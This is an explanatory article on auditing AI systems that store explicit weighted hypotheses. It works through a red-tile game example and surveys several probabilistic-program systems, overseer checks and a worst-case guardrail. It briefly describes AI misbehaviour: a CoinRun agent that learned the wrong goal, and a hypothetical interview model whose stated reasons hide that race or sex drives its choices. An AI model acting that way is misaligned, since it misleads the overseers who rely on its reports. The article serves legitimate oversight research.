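# Do AI systems that keep explicit hypotheses have beliefs that are easier to audit?

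## What is a machine belief, and what does an auditor need to know about it?

An explicit-hypothesis system is an AI system that stores two or more competing hypotheses about the world in a readable form, tracks the support for each, and uses them to predict or to act. In most current AI, developers instead train a neural network as a whole, from raw input to final output, and whatever it learns about the world is stored in a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote or labelled. A list of hypotheses appeals to auditors because they can read it. How much that helps depends on what a machine belief is and what the auditor needs to find out.

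Beliefs need checking separately from goals, because a system with a harmless goal can still do harm if its beliefs about the world are wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. Its map labels a stretch of highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An auditor would have to inspect the map to find this error, because the drone's goal is harmless.

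### Belief in working terms

No theory of belief is universally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, and ascribing beliefs to software is controversial. An auditor can work without a theory by treating a machine belief as a stored state that determines what the system predicts and chooses. The drone's map is a belief in this sense, whether or not the drone has a mind. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a belief in a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, as whatever guides the model when it responds, which need not be what the model holds to be true.

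Ward and colleagues turned the idea into a test, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false. An auditor can apply the test by changing the agent's inputs and watching what it does. The test cannot reveal beliefs that make no difference to the agent's behaviour in a given situation. For example, a drone that never flies near the highway behaves the same whether its map of the highway is right or wrong.

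Levine defines belief mathematically. An agent can't see the state of the world directly, but receives partial, noisy observations of it. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything it has seen and done so far. Each observation changes the distribution, and the agent chooses actions by their expected results. The hidden state can include lasting facts about how the world works (what a lever does) and passing ones (where a ball has rolled).

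None of this excludes neural networks. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine language models 16 questions about hundreds of cases in kidney-disease screening, the bluffing game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers fitted one number per case, a degree of belief, to some of the answers and checked whether it predicted the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the withheld answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

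A capable network also has beliefs in the working sense, so the argument for explicit hypotheses can't be that only systems with them have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had to work out the number from the model's answers, though for the best models a single stated probability gave them most of what they needed. An explicit-hypothesis system stores the number where someone can look it up.

### Three rules for a red tile

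Suppose an agent plays a video game in which it must escape from a series of rooms, and one room contains a red tile. The agent considers three hypotheses about the tile. It may be a key, which the agent picks up and carries to a locked door. It may be a switch, which opens a door elsewhere when the agent steps on it. Or it may have no effect. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on key, 0.3 on switch and 0.2 on no effect. The weight of a hypothesis before the agent sees the evidence is its *prior*.

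The agent steps on the tile. The tile stays where it is, and a moment later a door across the room opens. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is how probable this observation would be if the hypothesis were true. Key gets 0.1, because a key would normally have vanished into the agent's inventory. Switch gets 0.6, because some switches in the game work doors that are out of sight. No effect gets 0.3, because doors sometimes open on their own. These likelihoods happen to add up to 1, but they needn't, because each is a probability under a different hypothesis.

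Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. Each result is a *posterior*, the weight of that hypothesis after the evidence.

| Rule | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.17 |
| Switch | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.62 |
| No effect | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.21 |
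| Total | 1.0 | | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The total, 0.29, is the probability the agent assigned to this observation beforehand, across all three rules. The weight on switch has doubled, and the weight on key has gone from highest to lowest. The posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. If the agent steps on the tile again with the same result and the same likelihoods, the weights become about 0.04, 0.82 and 0.14.

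The probabilities matter because the agent acts on them. *Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) sets out the standard theory, in which a rational agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the next room also has a red tile, escaping is worth one point, and the agent has time for only one plan. Trying to carry the tile to the locked door works only if the tile is a key, while standing on it and then running for the far door works only if it is a switch. Before the observation, the first plan was worth 0.5 and the second 0.3. Afterwards they are worth 0.17 and 0.62, so the agent changes to the second plan.

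The same principle applies to working systems, which have many more than three hypotheses. These systems often represent each hypothesis as a probabilistic program (a program with random choices that describes how the data could have arisen) and keep a finite sample of weighted hypotheses, called particles, instead of a full list.

### The same game without a list

An end-to-end network is a neural network that developers train as a whole, from input to output, without fixing the meaning of any intermediate quantity in advance. To play the tile game, it takes in the colours of the pixels on the screen as numbers, passes them through layers of simple units, or neurons, and outputs a score for each possible move. The strength of each connection between neurons is also called a weight, but it is unrelated to the weight on a hypothesis. During training, an algorithm adjusts these connections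 to improve the network's results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the features that emerge as patterns the model learns, in contrast to hand-coded ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases don't understand the resulting mechanisms.

Such a network might step on the red tile and run for the far door exactly as the first agent does. It might even output the number 0.62, but as the probability of a move, such as "go right", rather than of a rule. The network has no labeled entry for the rule "red tiles are switches" that an auditor could open. Its connections may contain a pattern that amounts to that rule, and researchers have methods for looking for it.

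Training scores can fail to show overseers (the people or teams who check a system and can correct or stop it) what goal the system has learned. In an older experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small network from pixels to play CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Its training scores did not reveal this, because running to the end had always meant reaching the coin too.

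The agent's behaviour still allowed several explanations after the coin had moved, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall at the end". They describe the fault as a wrong goal, but one could also say that the agent wants coins and wrongly believes they are always on the right. Levine notes that behaviour can't settle this kind of question without further assumptions, since many pairings of a goal with a model of the world produce the same actions. A readable list of the agent's explicit hypotheses about coins would help an overseer if the fault lay in its beliefs, but if the agent had the wrong goal, the list could be accurate and the agent would still run past the coin.

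Choosing the right test is hard for the same reason. In another game from the same work, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed keys to open them. When chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still collected them before opening the remaining chests, even though this gained it nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of this game, sorts levels by whether they can distinguish an agent that pursues only chests from one that also pursues keys. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests can, but most with 3 keys and 10 chests barely can. An auditor who relies on behaviour therefore has to think of testing the agent on levels where keys outnumber chests.

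### Four questions for an audit

In AI policy the word "audit" usually means something larger than a check on one system's beliefs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for outside experts verifying a leading developer's safety and security claims, with access to confidential information, and they want such audits to cover the whole company. The narrower kind of audit at issue here would be one part of that work. It needs answers to four questions:

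1. Which possibilities does the system consider?
2. How strongly does it hold each one?
3. On what evidence?
4. Do these beliefs drive what it does?

The tile agent's hypotheses are key, switch and no effect. Suppose that the tile is really a trap, which opens a door to lure the agent into a pit. Trap isn't on the list, which amounts to a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so the agent's weight on trap won't change however many times it steps on the tile. Rescorla observes that leaving out hypotheses is one way to build prior information into a Bayesian system. An omission can also build in a mistake that the system can't correct by updating, so the auditor wants to see the whole list as well as the most probable hypothesis.

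An auditor needs to know how strongly the agent holds a belief, because an agent that gives a 0.62 probability to the tile being a switch is far from certain. An overseer who learns only that the agent "thinks the tile is a switch" might let it run across a bridge that the switch is supposed to hold up, but might stop it if they knew the agent saw a 0.38 chance of being wrong.

The evidence matters because an agent can reach the same posterior in different ways. If the agent reached 0.62 by watching the door open, and the overseer knows that the door was faulty that day, the weight on switch should fall back to its prior of 0.3. If 0.62 was the prior, the faulty door changes nothing. Rescorla gives the example of a blood test with 5 per cent false positives and 5 per cent false negatives, for a disease that 2.5 per cent of people have. A patient who tests positive has only about a 33 per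 cent chance of being ill. Someone who saw the test result but not the prior would guess far too high.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four conditions for calling a network's internal state belief-like. These are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which requires that the state drive behaviour. They worry about a language model that interviews job candidates and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations, when race or sex actually determines its choices. An explicit-hypothesis system could fail in the same way. Its *belief record*, the stored hypotheses, weights and evidence that an overseer can open, might have no effect on the part of the system that chooses the moves. The record is *faithful* if changing it changes the system's behaviour in the way its content implies. An auditor could test the tile agent by swapping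 the weights so that "key" has 0.62, then checking whether the agent now tries to pick the tile up.

### Reading, predicting and finding errors

A person may be able to read a model without being able to predict what it will do, and may manage both without noticing that it is wrong. Much of the vocabulary for these differences comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. The paper distinguishes three properties. *Decomposability* means that each part of a model has a plain meaning, and *simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. *Algorithmic transparency* is an understanding of the training procedure, such as a proof that it will settle on a single answer.

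The red tile example is decomposable, since every row of the table has a meaning in plain words, and simulatable, since anyone can redo the sum. With fifty thousand hypotheses, each row might be just as clear, but no overseer could work out by hand what the agent will do next. Lipton similarly argued that rule lists, decision trees and linear models, which people usually consider readable, are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a sufficiently large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

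He also distinguished all of these from after-the-fact explanations, which can be useful but can also be plausible and misleading. If the tile agent had a second program that wrote "I stepped on the tile because it is probably a switch", the sentence would be easy to read, but it would be evidence about the agent's beliefs only if the second program reported the weights the agent had used.

To find errors, an auditor also needs knowledge of the world to compare the model with. Lipton cites a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. Even a reader who understood the model's entry for asthma would need to know how hospitals treat these patients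 to see the danger.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people who are using it to estimate apartment prices. Participants who saw the workings of a small model were better at predicting its output, but showing people the workings made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

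## How do systems that keep explicit hypotheses work?

The tile agent received its three rules and their priors, and its arithmetic fitted in a small table. A working system has to produce its own hypotheses, usually from a range far too large to list, and weigh them using a calculation that a computer can finish. Designers have solved these problems in several ways, so an overseer who opens a belief record may find dozens of weighted rival hypotheses, thousands of lines of small rules, or a single program with no weight on it.

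### Running a program backwards

A probabilistic program for the red tile would first draw a rule, using the same priors as before (0.5 for key, 0.3 for switch and 0.2 for no effect). It would then draw whether the door opens, using the likelihoods (0.1, 0.6 and 0.3). Running the program forwards produces imaginary episodes. To learn from a real episode, the system *conditions* the program on what it observed, which means working out which draws probably led to that observation.

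The simplest method is *rejection sampling*. The system runs the program 1,000 times and discards every run in which the door stays shut. On average, 500 runs draw key, and 50 of those open the door. Another 300 draw switch, of which 180 open it, and 200 draw no effect, of which 60 open it. That leaves 290 runs. Switch accounts for 180 of them, or 0.62, as Bayes's rule gave. The method is wasteful because it discards 710 runs to learn from one observation, and hardly any run would match a long series of observations.

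*Importance sampling* keeps every run and gives it a weight. It also allows hypotheses to come from a source other than the prior, such as a neural network trained to propose likely hypotheses. Suppose the network proposes key with probability 0.2, switch with 0.6 and no effect with 0.2, and that ten draws produce two key particles, six switch particles and two no-effect particles. Each particle's weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the network's probability of proposing it. A key particle gets 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, a switch particle 0.18 ÷ 0.6 = 0.3 and a no-effect particle 0.06 ÷ 0.2 = 0.3. The total weights are 0.5, 1.8 and 0.6, and their shares are again 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21.

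The division cancels the generator's bias towards switch, but it can't correct for a rule that the generator never proposes. Ten random draws also won't usually fall in such convenient proportions. If they had come out as three, five and two, the share of switch would have been 0.53.

When observations keep arriving, designers often use *sequential Monte Carlo*, a family of sampling methods that approximate a whole series of distributions, such as the posterior after each new observation. For the tile it works like this:

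1. *Propose.* The system draws ten particles from the prior, say five key, three switch and two no effect.
2. *Weight.* The door opens, and the system multiplies the weight of each particle by its likelihood.
3. *Resample.* The system draws ten new particles from the old ones, with heavier particles more likely to be picked, and resets all the weights to be equal. It then waits for the next observation.

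| Rule | Particles | Weight of each after the door opens | Share of total weight | Particles after resampling | Share after the door opens again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Switch | 3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 6 | 0.82 |
| No effect | 2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.14 |

The exact posteriors after two openings are 0.04, 0.82 and 0.14. Ten particles come close to these here, though the draws in the table are lucky. Resampling moves particles to the plausible rules, but a rule that loses its last particle can't return through weighting. Many systems therefore add a *rejuvenation* step, which proposes a change to each particle and accepts or rejects it at random. The simplest version always accepts a change that raises prior times likelihood. After the first opening, it would always accept a change from key (0.05) to switch (0.18), and would accept the reverse with probability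 0.05 ÷ 0.18, or about 28 per cent. Because a single particle's hypothesis may change from one step to the next, an overseer needs to read the whole set to see what the system believes.

The belief record of such a system consists of the program, the observations that condition it, and the weighted particles. ProbComp (2026), a project that develops probabilistic programming tools, claims that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, can report "what they know, what they don't, and why". In the tile example, the shares cover the first two, and the likelihoods partly explain the "why". The project says the source code of its systems is partly written by engineers, partly learned from data, and partly translated from natural language. The three-rule program is entirely hand-written.

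### Characters as programs for drawing them

In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied these ideas to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their system, Bayesian program learning, represents a written character as a program for drawing it. The program sets the number of pen strokes and builds each stroke from a library of small movements. It also specifies whether each stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of earlier strokes. Each run adds small random variations to the strokes before rendering them as pixels, so one program yields many slightly different drawings of the same character.

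The priors come from how people draw characters. The researchers collected a dataset called Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets and records the pen movements as well as the finished images. They fitted the system's probabilities to 30 of the alphabets. A program with a common number of strokes, and movements that often follow one another, therefore starts with a higher prior than an unusual one.

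When the system sees a new character, it can't try every possible program, so fast routines work up from the pixels to propose candidates, each describing a way someone might have drawn the image. The system scores each candidate by its prior and by how well it accounts for the image, adjusts the most promising ones, and keeps a short list instead of the full posterior. The published example shows five programs for one character, with log-probability scores of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. If these are natural logarithms, the gap of 88 between the top two makes the best program more than 10³⁸ times as probable as the next. An overseer would see five readable hypotheses in this record, but practically all the weight would be on one.

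To judge whether another image shows the same character, the system refits the stored programs to that image and computes how probable they make the image. In the published example, the matching image scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794.

Lake and colleagues tested this on one-shot classification, in which a person or program sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Bayesian program learning had an error rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. The error rate was 13.5 per cent for a convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, and 8.0 per cent for a network that other researchers had optimized for the task. With only five alphabets to learn from, Bayesian program learning's error rate rose only to about 4 per cent, while the convolutional network's rose to between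 22 and 24 per cent.

That comparison is now more than a decade old. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by the same three researchers, listed a network that had reached an error rate of 1.5 per cent on the within-alphabet task. It had been trained on four times as many character classes, made by rotating the originals, and on randomly distorted images. When the researchers retrained another leading method on the original data, its error rate was 13.7 per cent. They acknowledged that their own system did not learn everything from scratch, because they had built in some knowledge of how people write. They decided that characters consist of strokes, so the system's hypotheses are about strokes. This built-in knowledge helps explain both the system's low error rate and its readable record.

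### Hypotheses that print as sentences

A program of pen strokes is easy to draw but awkward to put into words. Models of time series, such as monthly sales or yearly temperatures, can be easier to describe. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) presents a system that takes a series of numbers and writes a report on the patterns in it. The system was an early version of what became known as the Automatic Statistician.

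Its hypotheses are formulas in a small language. The basic terms stand for constant, linear, smooth, and periodic curves, and for uncorrelated noise. Each term is a *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly a curve's values at two moments are correlated. For instance, a periodic kernel strongly correlates values that are a whole number of cycles apart. Adding two kernels describes a series that is the sum of two curves, and multiplying them lets one modify the other. A changepoint operation switches from one pattern to another at some date.

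The system begins with simple formulas and repeatedly extends the best one so far, which makes the search *greedy*. For each candidate it tunes the numerical parameters and then computes the Bayesian information criterion:

score = −2 × log(likelihood) + (number of parameters) × log(number of data points)

A lower score is better, and the second term penalizes complexity. With 400 data points, the natural logarithm is about 6, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.

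The system uses two lookup tables to turn the winning formula into English. It first multiplies the formula out into a sum of products. In each product it picks one kernel as the noun and turns the others into modifiers, so "periodic × linear" becomes a periodic function with linearly varying amplitude. Given 400 years of data on the sun's output, the system printed, among other things, that there was a constant level from 1643 until 1716, and "an approximately periodic function with a period of 10.8 years" before and after. The constant level is the Maunder minimum, a time when sunspots almost vanished, and the periodic function is the solar cycle. The reader has to make these connections, because the system's language describes only the shapes of curves.

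The designers also changed the language with readers in mind, which is why the reports read well. An earlier version included a kernel that could capture a long trend and a short-term wobble in one component, and they removed it partly because nobody could describe the result simply.

However, the report describes only one model. A greedy search discards the runners-up, so the reader can't tell whether another formula scored almost as well. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with AutoGP, a system that searches a closely related language but keeps a weighted collection of formulas.

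AutoGP gives each rule of the grammar a probability, which defines a prior over formulas, and draws its particles from that prior. It then takes in the data in growing batches. After each batch, it reweights every particle by how well that particle predicted the new points, and resamples if the weights have become too uneven. Rejuvenation edits the formulas. Some edits replace a randomly chosen part of a formula with a new one. Others wrap new material around an existing part, so that "linear" can become "linear + periodic" without losing the slope already learned. The system accepts or rejects each edit at random, with a probability set so that the particles keep approximating the posterior.

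The belief record is a list of particles, each holding a formula, its numerical parameters, an estimate of the noise and a weight. In speed tests, Saad and colleagues used 48 particles to match the 48 parallel threads of their server. In their example of how the record changes as data arrive, the formulas disagree widely at first, and then a linear trend dominates. Later the weight divides between two accounts of a seasonal pattern, one in which the swings stay the same size and one in which they grow with the trend. The second account eventually dominates. The one-model report would not have shown that both explanations were plausible for a time.

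A weighted set can also be used to estimate probabilities that are not stored in it. To estimate the probability that a series contains a periodic component, AutoGP adds up the weights of all the particles whose formulas include the periodic term. If those particles account for 70 per cent of the total weight, the estimate is 0.7. Such estimates approach the exact posterior probability as the number of particles grows.

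AutoGP didn't lose accuracy by keeping several hypotheses. Greedy search forecast about as well as AutoGP on three of eight test series and worse on the other five. On a benchmark of 1,428 monthly economic series, AutoGP had lower forecast errors than all the statistical and neural methods in the comparison, and took about 35 seconds per series. However, time series are well suited to readable hypotheses, because each is a single sequence of numbers and statisticians had already named most of the patterns that matter.

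### World models that a language model writes

Besides describing past data, an agent has to predict what each of its possible actions would do. The part of the system that makes these predictions is called its world model. Nobody has a ready-made grammar for how arbitrary games or devices work, so researchers have turned to large language models, which were trained on a great deal of code, to write world models as ordinary programs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this approach increasingly prominent and stresses that people can inspect, replay and verify the programs separately from the language model.

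WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024, *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*) keeps one such program. It works in simple grid games, where it receives the state as a list of objects with names and positions. The program has one Python function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and another that predicts the reward. A separate planning routine uses the program to look ahead and choose every move, except for a small share made at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once the language model has built this simulation of the world, ordinary code can predict the next state without it.

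A candidate program has to meet two conditions. It must reproduce every transition and reward the agent has recorded, and it must be optimistic, meaning that under the program some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward. A program that rewards touching the key would qualify, even if the real game doesn't. The agent then touches the key and learns whether doing so earns a reward.

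This makes exploration efficient but the record harder to interpret. Among the programs that fit the data, the system chooses one that predicts success, even if another is more probable. An auditor who found "touching the key earns a reward" in the record might mistake a hopeful guess for a conclusion from evidence. To tell the difference, the auditor would have to search the agent's stored experience for a case in which it touched the key.

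When a program fails a condition, WorldCoder shows the language model the failures and asks for a repair, and repeated repairs produce a tree of candidate programs. To decide which one to repair next, it keeps a probability distribution for each program over the chance that another repair will produce a perfect fit. A program that explains 60 per cent of the data starts with an expected success rate of 4/7, or 0.57, and one failed repair lowers this to 0.5. These numbers are not degrees of belief in the programs, since a program known to be wrong can have a high score if it looks easy to fix. Once a program meets the conditions, the agent acts on it alone and gives no weight to any rival. WorldCoder therefore falls outside the definition of an explicit-hypothesis system, although its one hypothesis is fully readable.

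A single program also becomes harder to write as the world gets more complicated. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. In a video game, one program might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. A language model writes these programs from short stretches of play. The system turns each prediction into a probability distribution that peaks at the predicted value and gives every other value a little probability. Where a program makes no prediction, every value gets the same probability.

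To combine the programs, the system raises the probability each program gives an outcome to the power of that program's weight, then multiplies the results. It does this for every outcome and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose two programs both predict whether a door will open. One gives opening a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 2, and the other gives it 0.2 and has a weight of 1. The product for opening is 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162, and for staying shut 0.1² × 0.8 = 0.008. The combined probability of opening is therefore 0.162 ÷ 0.170, or about 0.95.

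A weight in PoE-World measures how much influence a small program has on the joint prediction, so it can be 2, which a probability can't. The system sets all the weights together to make the joint prediction fit the recorded play as well as possible, then deletes programs whose weights fall below a threshold. The posteriors on key, switch and no effect had to sum to 1 because only one of those rules could be true, but the rules about skulls and pressing left can both be true, and both can have high weights. An overseer would be wrong to treat PoE-World's weights as the system's confidence in each rule.

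Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with more opponents or a rearranged map. Montezuma's Revenge is hard because a player must do many things right before earning any points. For each game, the system was given a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then played for at most 3,000 steps. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstration earned no points, but the system scored 100 in both versions of the game. Every other method scored zero, including WorldCoder and a standard reinforcement-learning network with 20 million steps of practice. In Pong, the system did best among the methods with little data but still lost by about 12 points on average, while the network with 20 million steps won by 17.

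PoE-World's world model for Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long, while WorldCoder's was fewer than 100. The shorter program was easier to read but much less accurate. It wrongly allowed the player to fly around the map and fire bullets. On randomly chosen frames, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. In Lipton's terms, the longer model is decomposable but not simulatable, meaning that a person can understand its individual parts but cannot work through the whole model at once.

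For Montezuma's Revenge, the system also learned hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Removing them hardly changed the accuracy of its predictions, but it cut successful plans from five in nine attempts to two. An auditor who judges each part of the record only by its effect on prediction could therefore miss parts that matter a good deal to the agent's success.

These results depend on vision software that extracts a list of objects for PoE-World to read. The researchers had to adjust this software by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. The names and categories in the belief record also come from this software.

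### A new program for each question

The designs so far learn about one world at a time. People also reason about situations they have only just heard of, and no stored model will have a variable for everything that might come up. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed in *From Word Models to World Models* using a language model to translate background knowledge into statements that define a probabilistic program, observations into statements that condition it, and questions into queries. Bayesian inference on the program then produces the answer. Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that a fairly small language model is enough for this, because it only has to understand language and the program does the reasoning. He also describes the pieces of this approach as small-scale prototypes, well behind the industry's large networks.

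Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a fuller version, which writes the whole program for a new situation. They tested it on short stories about sports. A story might report who won several tug-of-war matches and add that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first, then ask how strong Kay is and who will win next. The system proceeds in stages:

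1. A language model translates the observations and questions into code, using names for quantities that the program has yet to define.
2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to try harder, and lists which quantities depend on which.
3. It writes a probabilistic program that defines all these quantities.
4. Rejection sampling runs the program until it has up to 1,000 runs that agree with the observations, and the system reads the answers off those runs.

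In the first two stages, the language model produces several candidates and the system uses a scoring prompt to pick the best. In the third, the system takes the first program that runs without errors. No stage compares finished programs by how well they predict the observations.

The belief record includes uncertainty about quantities within the program, such as Kay's strength, but not about the program itself. The surviving runs form a posterior over those quantities, so an overseer can see how uncertain the system is about them. The program's own assumptions are fixed numbers. One program reduced an athlete's pull to 0.7 of its normal value after a shoulder injury, and another multiplied it by 1.3 after an energy drink. Anyone can read these numbers and object to them, but the language model generated them with no supporting data, and the record contains no alternative values.

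The experiments compared the system's judgments with people's, so they measured how human the judgments were, not whether they were correct. In the first two, about 80 participants each judged stories with fuller or sparser background, and in the third, 20 participants judged stories to which other people had added unexpected details. The system generally matched people's answers better than the same language model did alone, most clearly in the third experiment, but the two did about equally well on biathlon stories. The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, which newer models have since surpassed, and Wong and colleagues expected stronger models to do better alone and to write better programs.

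The researchers also read the programs and found mistakes in the translation from English to code. In some cases, the English background stated that a team's speed was the average of its rowers' speeds, but the code computed something else. Many programs failed to carry an injury into later matches until the researchers supplied a library of functions for reasoning about time. The answers come from the code, so an overseer who read only the English would have missed both faults.

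Of these designs, AutoGP is the most similar to the tile agent's table. It keeps several rival hypotheses and gives each a weight that approximates its posterior probability. The systems that handle richer worlds rely on a language model to write their hypotheses, and none of them keeps a posterior over rival programs.

| Design | Form of a hypothesis | How many it keeps | Are the weights posteriors? | What proposes the hypotheses |
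|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | Program of pen strokes | A short list (five in the published example) | Approximately, among the candidates found | Routines that work up from the pixels, then local search |
| Automatic Statistician | Formula built from named kinds of curve | One | No, a score picks the winner | Greedy search through a grammar |
| AutoGP | Formula with numerical parameters | A chosen number of particles (48 in speed tests) | Yes, approximately | Random draws from the prior, then random edits |
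| WorldCoder | Python program for a whole game | One in use | No weight on the program in use | Language model |
| PoE-World | Short Python program for one regularity | Hundreds, used together | No, they are fitted measures of influence | Language model |
| On-demand model synthesis | Probabilistic program for one situation | One program, with up to 1,000 sampled runs | Yes within the program, none across programs | Language model |

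## What can an overseer check in a belief record, and do people catch more errors with one?

When a system keeps several weighted hypotheses, as AutoGP does, an overseer can read the record, edit part of it, rerun the calculation and see what changes. The tile agent's record is small enough to show the main operations.

1. *Read the rivals.* The overseer sees key, switch and no effect, and may notice that trap is missing.
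2. *Trace a weight to its evidence.* If an observation proves unreliable, as with the faulty door, the overseer can remove it and recalculate the weights.
3. *Add or delete a hypothesis and rerun.* Suppose the overseer adds trap with a prior of 0.1 and shrinks the other priors to make room. Trap gets the same likelihood as switch, 0.6, because a trap would open a door too. After one opening, switch has a weight of 0.50 and trap 0.19. After two, they have 0.63 and 0.23.
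4. *Test one hypothesis alone.* Suppose the agent steps on the tile 20 times and the door opens every time. The weight on switch rises above 0.999999. But the switch rule gives each opening a probability of only 0.6, so it predicts about 12 openings, and the chance of 20 in a row is about 1 in 27,000.
5. *Apply a cautious rule.* The overseer judges an action by its worst result under any plausible hypothesis, instead of by the average.

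Unlike the original table, the rerun with trap shows that both weights rise with each opening but their ratio stays the same, because the two rules predict the door equally well. The agent can never learn which rule is right by stepping on the tile, so it needs a different kind of observation, such as looking at the floor beyond the door.

Testing the switch hypothesis on its own matters because a posterior only compares the hypotheses on the list. Switch has a much higher posterior probability than key or no effect, but it is still a poor description of a door that always opens. ProbComp lists the ability to be debugged and tested as an advantage of probabilistic programs over neural networks, and this kind of check is one reason to take that claim seriously.

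Only some readable systems allow all five operations. AutoGP does, and it is fast enough for an overseer to rerun it many times. WorldCoder keeps a single program, which an overseer can only read and test. All five operations depend on the labels meaning what they seem to mean and on the agent acting on the record.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

Suppose the agent has seen the door open once and is considering standing on the tile and then running for the far door. If the tile does nothing, the door may close on the agent. The chance of harm is 0.02 if the tile is a key, 0.01 if it is a switch and 0.40 if it has no effect. Weighting these by the posteriors gives an average risk of 0.17 × 0.02 + 0.62 × 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.40, or about 9 per cent. The worst plausible case is 40 per cent. An overseer who tolerates a 10 per cent risk would allow the run if judging by the average, but forbid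 it if judging by the worst case.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if its estimated risk is too high. The paper assumes that one of the hypotheses that fit the data is correct, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail uses the highest risk estimate from any of these hypotheses, the real chance of harm can't be higher than that estimate.

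It is hard to decide which hypotheses to include, since a long enough list will contain some absurd theory under which any action is a disaster. In the version that makes the fewest assumptions about the data, the guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all the hypotheses ranked above it. In the tile example, "switch" ranks first, so its fraction is 1. The fraction for "no effect" is 0.21 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.25, and the fraction for "key" is 0.17.

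| Cutoff α | Hypotheses kept | Worst-case chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Switch, no effect, key | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | Switch, no effect | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | Switch | 0.01 |

With a cutoff of 0.3, the supposedly cautious rule puts the risk at 1 per cent, far below the average of 9 per cent.

Let δ be the chance of failure that the overseer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the cutoff α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis never drops out of the set and the real risk never exceeds the worst case. For a 5 per cent chance of failure and the no-effect rule's prior of 0.2, α has to be below 0.01. The no-effect rule has the lowest prior of the three rules, so the same cutoff also works for key and switch. The guarantee doesn't cover trap, because it requires the true hypothesis to start with a prior above zero.

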